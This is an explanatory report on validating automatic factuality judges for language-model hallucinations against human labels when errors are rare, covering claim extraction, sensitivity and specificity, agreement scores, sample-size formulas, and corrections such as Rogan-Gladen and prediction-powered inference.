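# Validating automatic factuality judges against human labels when errors are rare and subtle

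## What a factuality judge is and how it is checked against people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements, usually called hallucinations. A factuality judge is a program, usually another language model, that assesses whether the statements in such text are true. Developers run judges over large numbers of responses and publish the share of statements the judge marks as false as a hallucination rate. To check how reliable a judge is, they have people label some of the same text and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

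Comparing a judge with human labels is fairly easy when the text is full of obvious mistakes. It is harder with current models, which on many tasks get only a few statements in a hundred wrong, and those mistakes are easy to overlook.

### From a response to a verdict

The standard method first splits a response into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own, and one sentence often contains several. The judge then compares each claim with evidence and gives a verdict. Older judges gave a single verdict on the whole text, so a summary with one error scored the same as a summary with ten.

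Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, use a short example about the first Moon landing. According to the source text, Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, were part of the Apollo 11 mission, which launched on July 16, 1969, and they landed on the Moon four days later. According to the summary, Armstrong and Aldrin, both 39, took part in the mission and landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969. The summary is one sentence long and holds six claims:

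| Claim in the summary | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong took part in Apollo 11 | Same | Supported |
| Aldrin took part in Apollo 11 | Same | Supported |
| Armstrong was 39 | Armstrong was 38 | Error |
| Aldrin was 39 | Same | Supported |
| They landed on the Moon | Same | Supported |
| They landed on July 16, 1969 | Launch on July 16, landing four days later | Error |

Both errors are subtle, meaning that the claim looks plausible and stays so close to the source that only a detail-by-detail comparison exposes it. The number 39 and the date July 16, 1969 both appear in the source, but attached to a different man and a different event, so a reader who skims the summary for unfamiliar names and figures will find none. The age error comes entirely from the word "both". The date error is even arguable, since a generous reader could take the date to refer to the mission rather than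 the landing. Few people with the source in front of them would miss the error in another example from the same paper, where the source says the police let the company Philips go on trading and the summary says they ordered Amazon to shut down.

Often a user has simply asked a question and there is no source text, so the judge has to find its own evidence on the web. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is a widely used program for this. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts the claims, writes a Google query for each one, reads the results, and repeats this for five rounds before deciding whether the results support the claim. SAFE uses only the search snippets, never the full page. It may therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote deep inside a paper, or accept a false one because a snippet is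 ambiguously worded.

The judge built by Fan and colleagues searches for evidence in rounds. In each round it fetches five candidate sources and typically picks up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full. A model then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or another search is needed, for at most five rounds. The program shortens the collected text to the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words. The judge then answers whether the cited reference exists and is described correctly, and whether it supports the content. The claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no.

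The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement, which OpenAI used to test GPT-5 before release. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, lists all the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full response, browses the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

A judge gives no verdict on claims it fails to extract in the splitting step. OpenAI's judge extracts only claims relevant to the prompt, and Fan and colleagues' judge extracts only claims that come with a reference. A published error rate is therefore a share of the claims the judge extracted, which may differ from the claims a careful reader would pick.

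### Consistent with the source, or correct

Factual consistency is agreement with a given source text, while factual correctness is agreement with the world. Peisakhovsky and colleagues define a response as consistent if the source supports every piece of information in it.

A claim can be correct without being consistent with the source passage, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the Moon summary added that a third astronaut, Michael Collins, stayed in orbit. That is true, but the passage does not mention Collins, so the claim is correct but inconsistent. If the passage had given the wrong launch date, a summary that copied it would be consistent but incorrect.

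Judges confuse whether a statement is true with whether the source supports it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models as judges of consistency and found that they tended to pass true statements that the source did not contain, apparently because the statements matched what the models had learned in training. The models also flagged summaries for leaving details out, although their instructions were to check only what the summary did contain. A single judge can therefore miss errors and raise false alarms on the same text.

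HalluHard, the benchmark for which Fan and colleagues built their judge, tests for something between consistency and correctness. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and the judge checks the claim against that source. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the right details. But the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking that the reference exists would not catch this error, because the mistake is only visible from reading the paper.

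### Why developers use judges, and why people have to check them

Automatic judges are used mainly because checking claims by hand takes so much labour. To test their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and label the claims in 10 responses to research questions, a little over 120 claims. This took around ten hours, because the students had to understand the academic papers first. The benchmark covers 17 model configurations in three subject areas, with up to 1,500 claims per configuration in each area, or as many as 76,500 in total. At that pace, labelling them all by hand would take over 6,000 hours, roughly three years of full-time work, if the legal and medical claims went no faster. The judge's web searches for 10 responses cost about 11 cents, plus the fees for a small language model.

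A factuality judge is itself a language model, with many of the weaknesses of the models it checks. If it misses half the errors, the published hallucination rate may look excellent only because those errors weren't counted. Researchers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, which serve as the standard even though people also make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether a source supports the content of a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These figures are respectable for difficult material, but they come from a subject area where the tested models failed on 30% to 97% of claims, so the 120 claims probably included dozens of errors. If only 2% of claims were wrong, a set of 120 would contain two or three errors, and the students would disagree on more claims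 than that.

### The four outcomes

An error is the positive case, as a disease is in a medical test. Each claim has one of four outcomes: the judge flags an error, leaves an error unflagged (a missed error), flags a correct claim (a false alarm), or leaves a correct claim unflagged.

Four rates describe how this goes:

- The **error rate** is the share of all claims that are really wrong. Statisticians call it prevalence.
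- **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct claims that the judge leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that are real errors.

Some papers treat a supported claim as the positive case, which swaps sensitivity and specificity as defined above. A reader who misses this can easily mistake a judge that passes nearly every claim for one that catches nearly every error. Many papers also report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is the same under either convention.

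If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 16 of the errors (80%) and misses 4. It also flags 49 of the 980 correct claims (5%), and these are false alarms.

| | Claim really wrong | Claim really correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the claim | 16 caught errors | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| Judge leaves it alone | 4 missed errors | 931 correct claims left alone | 935 |
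| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge sounds good, with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Yet three out of four of its flags are wrong: precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%. The false alarms outnumber the caught errors because there are 49 times as many correct claims as wrong ones, so even a small slip rate on the correct claims produces a large pile. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × error rate) ÷ [sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)].

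A judge that never flagged anything would agree with perfect labels on 98% of the claims, so simple agreement does not show how well a judge detects errors. Sensitivity does, but here it is estimated from only the 20 claims that contain errors.

### How rare errors are now

An error rate of 2% is realistic for some tasks and wildly optimistic for others.

Error rates are among the lowest on ordinary questions that a model can look up. In 2025 OpenAI gave five of its models browsing access and tested them on LongFact (model-written questions that ask for detailed answers about objects or concepts) and FActScore (requests for biographies). Between 0.6% and 5.7% of claims were wrong, depending on the model and the question set. The AI news site Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. On prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of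 its claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

The 0.8% and 5.8% rates differ mostly because the first is per claim and the second is per response. If each claim in a ten-claim response has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the response has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one error. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit it uses.

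When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed these numbers to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and had changed them back by the next day. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI had not published the number of test items.

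The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and it counts responses that contain at least one error. OpenAI warns that it expects much higher error rates on these conversations than in everyday use. If the 4.2% comes from this test, the rate per claim in ordinary traffic is probably well below 4.2%, and the example's 20 errors in 1,000 claims may be too high.

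In HalluHard, by contrast, errors are common. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The benchmark deliberately includes obscure material, and half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Without web search, Fan and colleagues measured average hallucination rates of 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 60.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both among the strongest models of the time. With web search, the rates fell to 38.2% and 30.2%. These averages combine different units, because the judge scores whole responses in programming rather than individual claims. Rates also vary widely by subject. GPT-5.2 Thinking without search failed on 33.5% of legal claims and 75.3% of claims about research.

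Web search eliminated most crude errors, such as bad references. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The remaining errors are mostly like those in SimpleQA, with a real source and a wrong detail.

The results for a single model, GPT-5 Thinking, show how much depends on the task:

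| Task | What counts as an error | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-like prompts | A wrong claim | 1.1% | Aigazine |
| ChatGPT-like prompts | A response with at least one major error | 7.3% | Aigazine |
| SimpleQA, no web search | A wrong answer | 40% | OpenAI |
| HalluHard, no web search | A claim its cited source fails to support (in programming, a response with any hallucination) | 64.8% | Fan and colleagues |

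These tests differ in what they count as well as in difficulty, so the table should not be read as a single scale. But the error rates vary enormously, and they affect how often a judge's flags are right. If the judge from the example checks 1,000 claims, half of them wrong, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it catches 400 errors and raises 25 false alarms, so 94% of its flags are right. At an error rate of 0.8%, only about one flag in nine is right. A developer who validated this judge on HalluHard and then ran it on everyday conversations would get mostly false alarms, even if the judge spotted errors there as well as it did on the benchmark.

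## Statistical theory: how many errors a validation set needs

In the example of 1,000 claims with 20 errors, the judge agrees with the human labels on 947 claims (94.7%), which are the 16 errors it catches and the 931 correct claims it doesn't flag. A judge that never flags anything would agree on 98%, so a developer who chose between the two by agreement would choose the judge that catches no errors.

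### Scores that move with the error rate

This problem also arises in practice. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had three language models check the labels of 348 pairs of English sentences, each with one sentence labeled grammatical and the other ungrammatical. About 20 crowd workers had already judged every pair, and 19 labels (5.5%) were doubtful because at most half of the workers chose the sentence labeled grammatical. When the models had to pick the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but accepting every label without checking it would have scored about 94.5%. The models found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single crowd worker found 47%.

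When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more of the doubtful labels (38% to 52%), but they also flagged more good ones, and their agreement fell to between 81% and 90%. The labels concern grammar rather than facts, but the arithmetic is the same.

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

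Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would be expected to agree if each flagged as many claims as they actually did but picked them at random. In the example, people mark 2% of claims as wrong and the judge flags 6.5%, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.065 + 0.98 × 0.935 = 0.9176. Observed agreement is 0.947, so kappa is (0.947 − 0.9176) ÷ (1 − 0.9176), or about 0.36.

Another common score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the number of caught errors, divided by the sum of that figure, the false alarms and the missed errors. Here that is 32 ÷ (32 + 49 + 4), or 0.38. F1 does not count the correct claims that the judge leaves unflagged.

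The same judge gets very different scores on the set where half of the claims are wrong (400 caught errors and 25 false alarms):

| Score | The judge, 2% of claims wrong | The judge, 50% wrong | A judge that never flags, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 94.7% | 87.5% | 98% |
| Precision | 25% | 94% | Undefined |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

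The judge is the same in the first two columns. Kappa, like precision, rises because the set contains more errors, while agreement falls. A kappa of 0.75 on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the kappa the judge would reach on everyday output, and kappas from two papers are hard to compare unless their validation sets have similar error rates.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about the fact that kappa can be low when one category is rare, even if raters agree on most cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two pairs of raters, with each pair agreeing on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 where the two categories are about equally common and 0.32 where one dominates. They recommend the B-statistic instead, which stays close to the raw agreement rate when one category is rare. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017),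 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, prefer AC1 for similar reasons.

Both replacements are worse than kappa for validating a judge. In the example, B and AC1 are each about 0.94 for the judge that catches 16 errors and 0.98 for the judge that never flags, so they rank the useless judge higher, as agreement does. In Zec and colleagues' own data, three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. But one evaluator, like the judge that never flags, had put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the other two had found four and six community trials. If the purpose is to find the community trials, the low kappa is more informative than the high AC1.

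Balanced accuracy does not change with the error rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges and describe a real choice between two, tested on 1,000 outputs of which 83 broke a policy:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
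| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on agreement and F1, but Collot and colleagues call Judge A, which has higher balanced accuracy, the right choice because developers use judges to compare models. If one model's true violation rate is a percentage point higher than another's, the measured rate will be higher by only a fraction of a point, equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1. This fraction, known as Youden's J, ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. It is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B.

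This argument leaves out the noise that false alarms add. Whether a small difference between models shows up depends on J divided by the standard deviation of a single verdict. On these outputs, that ratio is nearly equal for A (1.55) and B (1.53). At a violation rate of 2%, it would be slightly higher for B (1.76) than for A (1.69).

Balanced accuracy also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, however rare errors are. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity has the same balanced accuracy (0.875) as the judge in the example, but on the 1,000 claims it would catch three more errors and raise 147 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy is still the best of the single scores for errors this rare, but a validation report should give sensitivity and specificity separately, with the four counts behind them, because readers can compute every other score from the counts.

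A good agreement score also justifies less than people tend to assume. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) criticises the habit of citing such a score as grounds for replacing human raters with a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons of two systems based on a judge's raw verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced but did not eliminate the risk of finding a difference that does not exist.

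### Only the errors count towards sensitivity

In the example, the developer estimates specificity from 980 correct claims and sensitivity from 20 incorrect ones. Labelling another 10,000 correct claims would make the specificity estimate almost exact but would not improve the sensitivity estimate.

Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the normal interval, extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) on either side of the observed share *p*, where *m* is the number of cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests, which often have thousands of questions.

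It works badly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small test sets with known true values. Even with 100 questions, normal intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if 20 out of 20 proved perfection. Intervals from resampling the data (the bootstrap) also came out too narrow. The Wilson interval did well, and Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items also favour it for a single share. Its formula is

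[*p* + *z*²/2*m* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a validation set of 1,000 claims contains only 20 errors, *m* is 20 for sensitivity, which is too small for Miller's method. If the judge catches 16 of those errors, the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%, so the judge may miss as few as one error in twelve or as many as two in five. The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 93.5% to 96.2%.

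F1 has the same weakness because it depends on the number of caught errors. To compute an interval for F1, Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts and draw many plausible sets of shares from the resulting distribution. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.5.

### The sample-size formula

A developer can turn the calculation round and start from the precision wanted. Suppose the estimate of sensitivity should be within a margin *d* of the truth. Setting *d* equal to the half-width of the normal interval and solving for the number of errors gives

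errors needed = *z*² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ *d*²,

where Se is the sensitivity the developer expects. Errors turn up at the error rate, so the number of claims to label is

*n* = *z*² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ (*d*² × error rate).

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give this formula for medical tests and credit it to Buderer, who brought the prevalence of the disease into the calculation in 1996. For an expected sensitivity of 80% it gives:

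| Margin on sensitivity | Errors needed | Claims at a 0.8% error rate | Claims at 2% | Claims at 5% | Claims at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 28 | 3,500 | 1,400 | 560 | 56 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 7,750 | 3,100 | 1,240 | 124 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 30,750 | 12,300 | 4,920 | 492 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 85,375 | 34,150 | 13,660 | 1,366 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims. At the pace of the HalluHard students, 3,100 claims would take about 260 hours and 12,300 would take over 1,000. Estimating specificity to within 2 points takes far fewer claims, about 470 if the expected specificity is 95%.

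These figures are somewhat low. The number of errors in a random sample varies, and 3,100 claims will contain fewer than 62 errors almost half the time. To have a 90% chance of at least 62, a developer would need to label about 3,650 claims. The formula also needs a guess at the share of errors the judge catches, which the study is meant to measure. If the judge catches only half, a 10-point margin requires 97 errors, or about 4,850 claims. All these figures also assume that people label every claim correctly, but human labelers make mistakes.

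The error rate in the formula has to come from the kind of output the judge will check. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives a medical example. Colon cancer is much more common among patients referred to a surgical clinic than among healthy people, so the sample size for a test meant for the clinic should be based on the clinic's prevalence. A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by oversampling outputs that are likely to be wrong, provided the analysis corrects for the oversampling.

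In published sample-size calculations, the "width" of an interval can mean either the margin on each side of the estimate or the full distance from end to end. *Evaluation of droplet digital PCR rapid detection method*, the protocol for a trial of a rapid blood-infection test, calculates a sample of 1,632 patients for a sensitivity of 85%, a prevalence of 3% and an interval "width of 10%". That sample gives a margin of 10 points on each side. An interval 10 points wide from end to end would take about 6,530 patients. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, uses the end-to-end meaning. For a sensitivity of 80% and a width of 10 points, it calculates a sample of 264 affected people, close to the 246 in the table.

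### A judge that missed nothing

Suppose the judge had caught all 20 errors. A judge that misses a share *q* of errors has a (1 − *q*)^*m* chance of catching *m* in a row. This chance falls below 5% once *q* exceeds roughly 3/*m*, so a judge that catches all *m* errors in a validation set may still miss up to about 3/*m* of errors in general. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 errors, the limit is 15% (14% by the exact calculation).

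To show that a judge misses fewer than 5% of errors, a developer therefore needs to test it on about 60 errors and have it catch them all. If 2% of claims contain errors, that takes about 3,000 claims. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 300 errors, again with no misses, and 15,000 claims.

The same rule applies to the human labels. If people read 120 claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, and the set can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

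### Comparing two judges

Developers often want to know which of two judges is better rather than how good either one is. If both judges read the same claims, the standard tool is McNemar's test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes its use for comparing language systems. The test uses only the claims on which exactly one judge is right, because the others do not help show which judge is better.

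To compare sensitivity, the developer runs the test on the real errors. If the judges are equally sensitive, each discordant error, caught by one judge and missed by the other, is as likely to favour one judge as the other. If all *k* discordant errors favour the same judge, the two-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this lopsided from equally sensitive judges) is 2 × (1/2)^*k*. This is 0.063 for five errors and 0.031 for six, so the exact test needs at least six discordant errors, all favouring the same judge, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one error favours the other judge, at least eight must favour the first, and if two do, at least ten must.

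Arawjo recommends a less strict version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result itself. It lowers the minimum from six to five.

On the 20 errors in the example, a second judge that caught 12 would have a sensitivity of 60%, against the first judge's 80%. That difference could not be statistically significant, however the errors they caught overlapped. Even if the first judge caught all 12 of those errors plus four more, p would be 0.125. The gap must be at least six errors, or 30 percentage points, to be significant. If the true gap is only 10 points, any significant gap measured on this set will be at least three times the true one. Card and colleagues warn generally about this kind of exaggeration from small samples.

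Tang and Qu faced the same limit when they compared their best language model with a panel of three people at finding the 19 doubtful labels. The model's F1 was 0.077 lower than the panel's, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.304 to +0.150, and their preregistered main test was inconclusive.

How many errors would be enough? Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons. For a test at the 0.05 threshold with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

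*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference ÷ (difference)².

Suppose 20% of the errors are caught only by the first judge and 10% only by the second. The judges' catch rates then differ by 0.10, with a per-error variance of 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29, so the study needs about 228 errors, or 11,400 claims at a 2% error rate. It needs fewer if the judges tend to catch the same errors, because less disagreement lowers the variance.

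Errors and correct claims need separate McNemar's tests. In the example, the judge catches 16 errors that a judge that never flags anything would miss, but it also raises 49 false alarms that the never-flagging judge would avoid. A single test on all the claims would therefore favor the never-flagging judge, with p below 0.001.

### Claims from the same response

All the calculations so far treat claims as independent, but claims from one response are not, because they share a topic, a source and a writer. If the model has confused two people with the same name, several claims may be wrong for the same reason, and a judge that misses one of these errors will probably miss the others.

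A standard approximation for the loss is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of claims per response and ρ is the correlation between claims within a response, from 0 for unrelated claims to 1 for claims that always stand or fall together. With ten claims per response and a correlation of 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

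The correlation can be much stronger than that. Miller measured the effect on three question sets, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9, which reduces the 9,622 questions to the equivalent of roughly 1,030. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment raised the standard error by only 10%. These figures describe models answering questions, not judges checking claims, and there is no reason to expect one value to suit every validation set, so the developer has to estimate the design effect from the data.

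For sensitivity, the relevant *m* is the number of errors per response, which is usually small when errors are rare. If errors come in pairs, and the judge's success on one correlates at 0.5 with its success on the other, the design effect is 1.5. A 10-point margin then requires 93 errors instead of 62, and therefore 4,650 claims.

In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic advises grouping by the unit that researchers drew at random. For a factuality judge, that is normally the response, or the prompt if the set contains several responses to each. Miller's correction needs a fair number of groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small samples, intervals with this correction were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. This matters for small validation sets with many claims per response, such as the students' 120 HalluHard claims,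 which came from only 10 responses. Labeling a few claims from each of many responses is usually better than labeling every claim from a few.

### Scoring whole responses

Many developers publish the share of responses with at least one error, and a judge flags a response if it flags any claim in it. Both steps change the numbers. Take the judge from the example and give it responses of ten claims each, with errors and verdicts independent from claim to claim:

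| | Per claim | Per response |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 88% |
| Specificity | 95% | 60% |
| Precision | 25% | 33% |
| Agreement | 94.7% | 65% |

Specificity falls to 0.95^10, or 0.60, for whole responses because a fully correct response passes only if the judge wrongly flags none of its ten claims. The judge flags 49% of responses when only 18% contain an error. To wrongly flag only 5% of correct responses, it would need a specificity of about 99.5% per claim.

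The improvement in sensitivity is partly spurious. About 7 of the 88 points come from responses where the judge misses every real error but flags a correct claim, which the response-level score counts as a success. Detecting these cases requires labels that record which claim is wrong, rather than a single verdict on the whole response.

Counting responses instead of claims does not make errors easier to collect either. The 3,100 claims that contain about 62 errors make up 310 responses, of which about 57 contain an error, or fewer if errors cluster. A developer who publishes an error rate per response needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity per response, because the table's conversion from claims holds only if errors and slips are independent. Correcting a judged error rate requires the same two rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues,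 2026) counts the wrong and the correct items in the human-labelled set separately.

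## Statistical theory: estimating an error rate with an imperfect judge

A published hallucination rate is often just the share of claims that the judge flags. In the 1,000-claim example, that share is 6.5%, while the true error rate is 2%.

### Why the raw count is biased

A judge's flags are a mixture of caught errors and false alarms. If *e* is the true error rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share of claims the judge flags is on average

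*r* = Se × *e* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the expected share of claims flagged is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065, or 6.5%, while the true error rate is 2%. The judge raises 49 false alarms and misses 4 errors, so its count is 45 too high. Judging more claims doesn't remove this bias, because a million claims would still give 6.5%, only more precisely.

False alarms and missed errors cancel when the true error rate equals (1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 20% for this judge. The raw count is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. The judge would report a 5% error rate for a model that made no errors, and 42.5% for a set where half the claims are wrong. A judge that raises very few false alarms can understate even a low error rate. With 50% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, false alarms and missed errors cancel at about 1%, and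 a true rate of 2% is reported as 1.5%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true error rate:

*e* = (*r* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. In the example, it gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.02, which is the true error rate.

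The corrected rate is exactly right only because the example supplies the true sensitivity and specificity. If the developer had measured specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 0.7%. At 96% it would be 3.3%. Below 93.5% it would be negative, and the code that Lee and colleagues provide would set it to zero. Mistakes in sensitivity matter much less, since using 70% or 90% instead of 80% changes the corrected rate only to 2.3% or 1.8%. Specificity applies to the 98% of claims that are correct and sensitivity to the 2% that are wrong, so a small mistake in specificity changes the result about 49 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity.

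Lee and colleagues turn this into a variance formula. They use the delta method, which takes the variance of each measured input, multiplies it by the square of how strongly the result responds to that input, and adds up the products. Per unit of change, the corrected rate responds by 1/J to the flagged share, by (1 − *e*)/J to specificity and by −*e*/J to sensitivity, where J is Youden's J, Se + Sp − 1. Their paper treats a correct response as the positive case, so its "sensitivity" is specificity here. After conversion the formula is

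variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*c* + *e*² × Se(1 − Se)/*w*] ÷ J²,

where *n* is the number of claims that only the judge has read, and *c* and *w* are the numbers of correct and wrong claims in the human-labelled set. The first term shrinks as the judge reads more claims, which is cheap. The other two shrink only when people label more.

Suppose the judge has read unlimited output and people have labelled the 1,000 claims in the example. Lee and colleagues recommend a 95% interval that adds a few imaginary cases to each count to work better in small samples. Here it runs from 0.1% to 4.0%. A developer who ignored the judge and counted the 20 errors would get a more precise estimate than the corrected one, with a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 3.1%.

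Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 94% of the remaining variance. Correcting a low error rate therefore takes labels on many correct claims, so a validation set full of errors is poor for this purpose, although the sample-size calculations showed that it is good for measuring sensitivity. Lee and colleagues offer a rule, derived for nearly perfect judges, for dividing the labels between correct and incorrect claims. The rule uses the share of claims the judge flags, which here is more than three times the true error rate, and would make about 12% of the labelled claims errors. In the example, this gives a variance about 5% larger than labelling at random, not counting the work of finding the extra errors.

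### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the claims, and the developer compares their error rate with the judge's on that sample. In the example, the judge flags 65 claims and people find 20 errors, so the judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high. The developer then estimates the true error rate by subtracting 4.5 points from the share of claims the judge flags in the rest of the output.

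The same arithmetic can start from the human count:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + (judge's rate on all output − judge's rate in the sample).

Writing the method this way makes it easier to see that it can overcorrect. Suppose that by chance the judge flags 75 of the sampled claims instead of 65. The sample then appears to contain slightly too many errors, so the method lowers the human count by a full percentage point. But three out of four flags are false alarms, so ten extra flags suggest only two or three extra errors.

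The tuned form (often called PPI++) multiplies the bracket by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 removes the judge's contribution, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. With unlimited judged output, the best weight for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of flagged claims that are wrong minus the share of unflagged claims that are wrong. In the example, this weight is 16/65 − 4/935, or about 0.24, so ten extra flags in the sample lower the estimate by 0.24 points instead of 1.

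### How many labels each method needs

This comparison of the methods assumes that the judge has evaluated unlimited output, people label *m* randomly drawn claims, and their labels are correct and independent. Each method's variance is then a constant divided by *m*, so the ratio of two methods' constants is the ratio of the numbers of labels they need for equal precision.

For human counting the constant is *e*(1 − *e*). For Rogan-Gladen, a random sample contains *em* wrong claims and (1 − *e*)*m* correct ones, and putting these into the variance formula leaves [(1 − *e*) × Sp(1 − Sp) + *e* × Se(1 − Se)] ÷ J². For plain prediction-powered inference it is the variance of the difference between the human label and the verdict, which is the share of false alarms plus the share of missed errors, minus the square of the bias. For the tuned form it is *e*(1 − *e*) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation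 between human labels and verdicts, and

ρ² = J² × *e*(1 − *e*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)] = 0.5625 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.0608 = 0.181.

| Method | Constant in the example | Labels relative to human counting | Labels for a margin of ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counting alone | 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 | 1 | 3,010 |
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.98 × 0.0475 + 0.02 × 0.16) ÷ 0.5625 = 0.0884 | 4.5 | 13,590 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 0.049 + 0.004 − 0.045² = 0.0510 | 2.6 | 7,830 |
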